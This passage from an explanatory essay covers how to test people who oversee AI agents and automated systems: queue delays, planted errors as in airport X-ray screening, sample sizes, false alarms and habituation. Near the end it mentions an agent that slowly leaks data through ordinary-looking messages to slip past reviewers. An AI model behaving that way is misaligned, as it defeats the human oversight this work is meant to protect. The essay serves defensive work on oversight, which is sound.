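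Reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16.3 seconds with the short prompt and 33.2 seconds with the screen that explained an action's consequences. If these were averages and 100 requests arrived each hour, the results would be:

| Average review time | Share of time busy | Average time to clear a request | Cleared within one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 s | 45% | 30 s | 87% |
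| 33.2 s | 92% | 7.1 min | 13% |

Doubling the review time makes the total time, including waiting, about 14 times as long. The delay matters most when the machine goes ahead unless someone objects in time. If each request took effect after one minute, and waiting did not affect the catch rates in the experiment (45% with the short prompt and 76% with the better screen), a reviewer would stop about 39% of unsafe requests in time with the short prompt and only 10% with the better screen. If the machine waited for approval instead, the better screen would still catch more unsafe requests, but the work would go more slowly.

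The estimate assumes that one reviewer handles requests in order of arrival, without breaks. It also assumes that requests arrive at random, at a steady average rate. This may be realistic for a reviewer responsible for many agents, but a single agent that stops to wait for an answer cannot add to the queue while it waits. Finally, the estimate assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are short and a few are very long. If every review took exactly 33.2 seconds, the average time to clear a request would be 3.8 minutes instead of 7.1.

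Using medians as averages probably makes the queue look shorter than it would be. In an exponential distribution, the average is about 1.44 times the median, so a median of 33.2 seconds implies an average of 47.9. The reviewer could then handle only 75 requests an hour, and the backlog would grow by about 25 every hour. With the short prompt, the average time to clear a request would rise from 30 seconds to 68. Anyone planning a real system should measure average review times instead.

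Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average time to clear a request, including waiting, from seven minutes to about 42 seconds, with reviews still averaging 33.2 seconds each. Most of the seven minutes comes from having too little spare capacity, so speeding up each review is only one way to shorten it.

### Planted errors at airport X-ray machines

Airports have long used planted errors to test whether X-ray screeners notice weapons. In a method called *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag as it passes through the machine. To look realistic, the weapon has to darken whatever lies in front of or behind it. If the bag lets through half the X-rays at one point and the weapon would let through a fifth, the combined image should show a tenth. Some systems instead show a stored image of an entire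 bag with a weapon inside.

A screener who spots the weapon presses a button. The software then reveals that it was planted and removes it, so the screener can check the real bag. If the screener lets the bag pass, the software reports the miss. The EDPS notes that planted threats appear at unpredictable intervals and screeners get immediate feedback, so the method both trains and tests them.

Airports and governments rarely publish screeners' catch rates because the figures could help an attacker. Laboratory experiments show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that newly trained US airport screeners also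 missed more threats when threats were rare.

Some of these misses may come from hasty key presses. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. In later studies, though, misses remained common in some harder searches. A short delay with an undo button might therefore help people who approve machine actions too quickly.

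Planting threats makes them less rare, which may keep screeners more alert. That is useful if the planting continues. But if an airport planted weapons for a month and then stopped, the catch rate from that month would probably overstate how well screeners did afterwards.

Screeners may also learn to recognise the fakes. A planted gun might have unnaturally sharp edges, appear in an impossible position, or come from a small library they have seen many times. Suppose screeners recognise 20% of the planted weapons as fakes and catch all of those, but catch only 60% of the rest. Their measured catch rate would be 68%, but they would catch only 60% of similar real weapons.

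Errors planted among an AI agent's requests could have similar flaws, such as a file name that does not exist in the project or a command unrelated to the task. Testers could check for this by mixing planted errors with real ones from past incidents and asking experienced reviewers to tell them apart. If the reviewers do better than guessing, the planted errors need more work. Adapting real failures to the reviewer's current project helps, as does replacing them over time.

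### How many planted errors are enough

If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching n planted errors in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer's miss rate is below 5%, the test must contain enough errors that someone with a 5% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all. That takes 59 errors, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299. Dividing three by the target miss rate gives a quick approximation, here 60 and 300.

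To support the same claim of a miss rate below 5%, a test that allows one miss has to include 93 errors, and a test that allows two has to include 124. Testers must fix the length in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they keep adding errors until the reviewer passes.

Even good reviewers often fail a test that allows no misses. Someone who misses only 1% of errors has a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer to good reviewers but takes more time.

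If a reviewer sees 200 requests a day and one of them is a planted error, a test with 59 errors takes about 12 working weeks, and a test with 299 takes more than a year. An organisation can finish sooner by combining results from several reviewers, but it then learns only the team's average, which is all Anthropic learned from its single planted command.

The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the machine proposes something dangerous. If it does so 1,000 times a year, a 5% miss rate lets 50 dangerous actions through and a 1% rate lets ten through. If ten is still too many, even a perfect score on 299 planted errors is not enough to show the reviewers are good enough. The organisation then has to run a longer test or reduce the number of dangerous proposals that reach reviewers.

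### False alarms and disputed answers

Testers also need to record false alarms, where overseers reject good decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that Article 14 may give developers a reason to make overseers too suspicious, for example with constant warnings that the system could be wrong. The resulting false alarms would harm the organisation using the system and the people its decisions affect.

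A second person can check which of the reviewer's refusals were necessary. Ideally, this person does not know what the reviewer decided, so the refusals should be mixed with approvals. Suppose a reviewer refuses 60 of 2,000 ordinary requests, and the check finds that 45 of the refusals were unnecessary. If nearly all the approved requests were harmless, the false-alarm rate is about 2.3%. Together with a 90% catch rate on planted errors, this gives a d′ of about 3.3.

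The second person should also check some approvals, since these may contain kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Random checks alone are inefficient when errors are rare. If one approval in 1,000 is wrong, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 will contain no errors. The EDPS adds that such checks come too late for people already harmed, and that errors affecting particular groups can go unnoticed if the sample includes too few of their cases.

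Some decisions have no agreed answer to test reviewers against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI system for choosing job candidates whose developer considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer would then have evidence that the system is unfair by the developer's rule, but the employer might still judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might disagree with both. Testers can still plant clear errors, such as a system ignoring a candidate's qualifications. For disputed cases, they can report how often reviewers agree with one another, but they should not call this a catch rate.

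### Late in the shift and months later

Testers should plant errors at random times throughout a shift to see whether attention declines. If the catch rate falls from 90% early in a shift to 80% late in it, testers need about 200 planted errors in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual significance level. A much smaller test that finds no difference is weak evidence that reviewers stay alert.

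Reviewers can also change over months, as they learn when to trust the machine or simply get used to agreeing with it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people using algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They propose separating the immediate effect of an algorithm from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it. Here is an invented example:

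| Reviewers' experience | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the machine's help | 70% |
| Use the machine for the first time | 80% |
| Have used it for six months | 65% |
| Lose it after six months of use | 60% |

The machine's immediate effect is a gain of ten percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi call the change from 80% to 65% the *habituation effect*. This 15-point drop more than cancels the gain, so after six months people with the machine do five points worse than people who never had it. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the machine with people who never had it. The first group does ten points worse, which suggests that using the machine has weakened their own skills. A one-day test would have found only the initial gain.

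To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly divide reviewers into groups. Some groups would use the machine throughout, some would never use it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing the groups on the same date keeps changes in the work from being mistaken for changes in the reviewers. A common alternative is to turn the machine's help on for some cases and off for others, but this can mislead because habits from the assisted cases carry over to the rest.

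The method assumes the machine stays the same throughout the trial, which is hard to ensure with an AI agent whose developer updates it every few weeks. An organisation could keep the old version running for the reviewers in the trial, or run a shorter trial, which would reveal less about long-term habits.

### The person, the machine and both together

To find out whether oversight improves decisions, testers have to compare the machine-reviewer pair with the machine alone. Testing the reviewer alone is also useful. If the pair does worse than the machine, review makes decisions worse on average. The machine is what makes them worse on average if the pair does worse than the reviewer.

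In Skitka's simulator experiment, for example, students with the automated aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events out of 100, about five more than students without it. But the aid was right on 88 events, so a machine carrying out the aid's instructions without a human would have scored 88, and the students added less than one correct response to that. They corrected roughly five or six of the aid's 12 errors but made about five of their own on events where it was right.

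The total number of errors doesn't show how serious they are. If reviewers correct errors that would have killed someone and add ones that only waste time, their work may be worthwhile even when the total stays the same. Testers should therefore either report serious errors separately or weight each error by the harm it causes.

Wang and Baiocchi cite a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes this three-way comparison, using a trial in which a judge made pretrial release decisions with and without an algorithm's advice. The right decision in such cases is hard to know, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

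A test can also vary the quality of the machine's advice. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some got no AI recommendations, some got recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others got them from a system without this protection. The professionals followed the fair recommendations no more readily than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An organisation that tested its reviewers only with the fair system could easily have mistaken its good results for good oversight.

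### Objections to planted errors

Planting errors involves deceiving staff, and people who discover a secret test may stop trusting their employer. An organisation can reduce the deception by telling reviewers that planted errors will appear, though not when, and how it will use the results. Airport screeners, for example, generally know that some of the weapons they see are not real. Planted errors can also upset people. Online moderators already see violence and child abuse, often with little support, so adding more such images to test them would be hard to justify when testers could study past decisions instead.

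If reviewers can be fired for a miss, they are likely to refuse more requests to be safe. Reviewers can also be pressured not to intervene. The EDPS describes Polish employment offices where advisers could officially overrule a system that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some managers discouraged or banned them from doing so. Planting errors in those offices would have measured the effect of the managers' rules as much as the advisers' ability. Testers therefore need to ask reviewers privately why they let an error through, and to keep the results out of decisions about pay or dismissal.

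Planted errors also take time away from real work. This hardly matters to a reviewer with time to spare, but even a few can slow a busy queue. In the example with an average review time of 33.2 seconds, one planted request per hour would raise the average time to clear a request from 7.1 minutes to 8.1. A reviewer who mistakes a real emergency for a test also creates a safety risk, so the software should reveal a planted error as soon as the reviewer responds and treat every other alarm as real. It must also prevent a planted command from running if someone approves it.

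People often pay more attention when they know they are being tested. If the catch rate is high in the first month and then falls, the later rate is probably a better guide to ordinary work. Testing at a low rate all year makes such a drop easier to see than an annual exercise on a date everyone knows.

Testers can plant only the failures they imagine. A reviewer who catches 299 dangerous deletions may still miss an agent that slowly leaks data through ordinary-looking messages. An attacker will choose actions that look harmless, so testers should ask people who did not design the safeguards to invent some of the errors.

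A pass also applies only to the speed and the machine tested. A reviewer who needs an average of 33.2 seconds per request can handle at most 108 an hour, so they might pass at 100 requests an hour but fall steadily behind at 110. An organisation should therefore record the rate of requests, the screen, the version of the machine and the types of error used in the test, and test again when any of these changes substantially.
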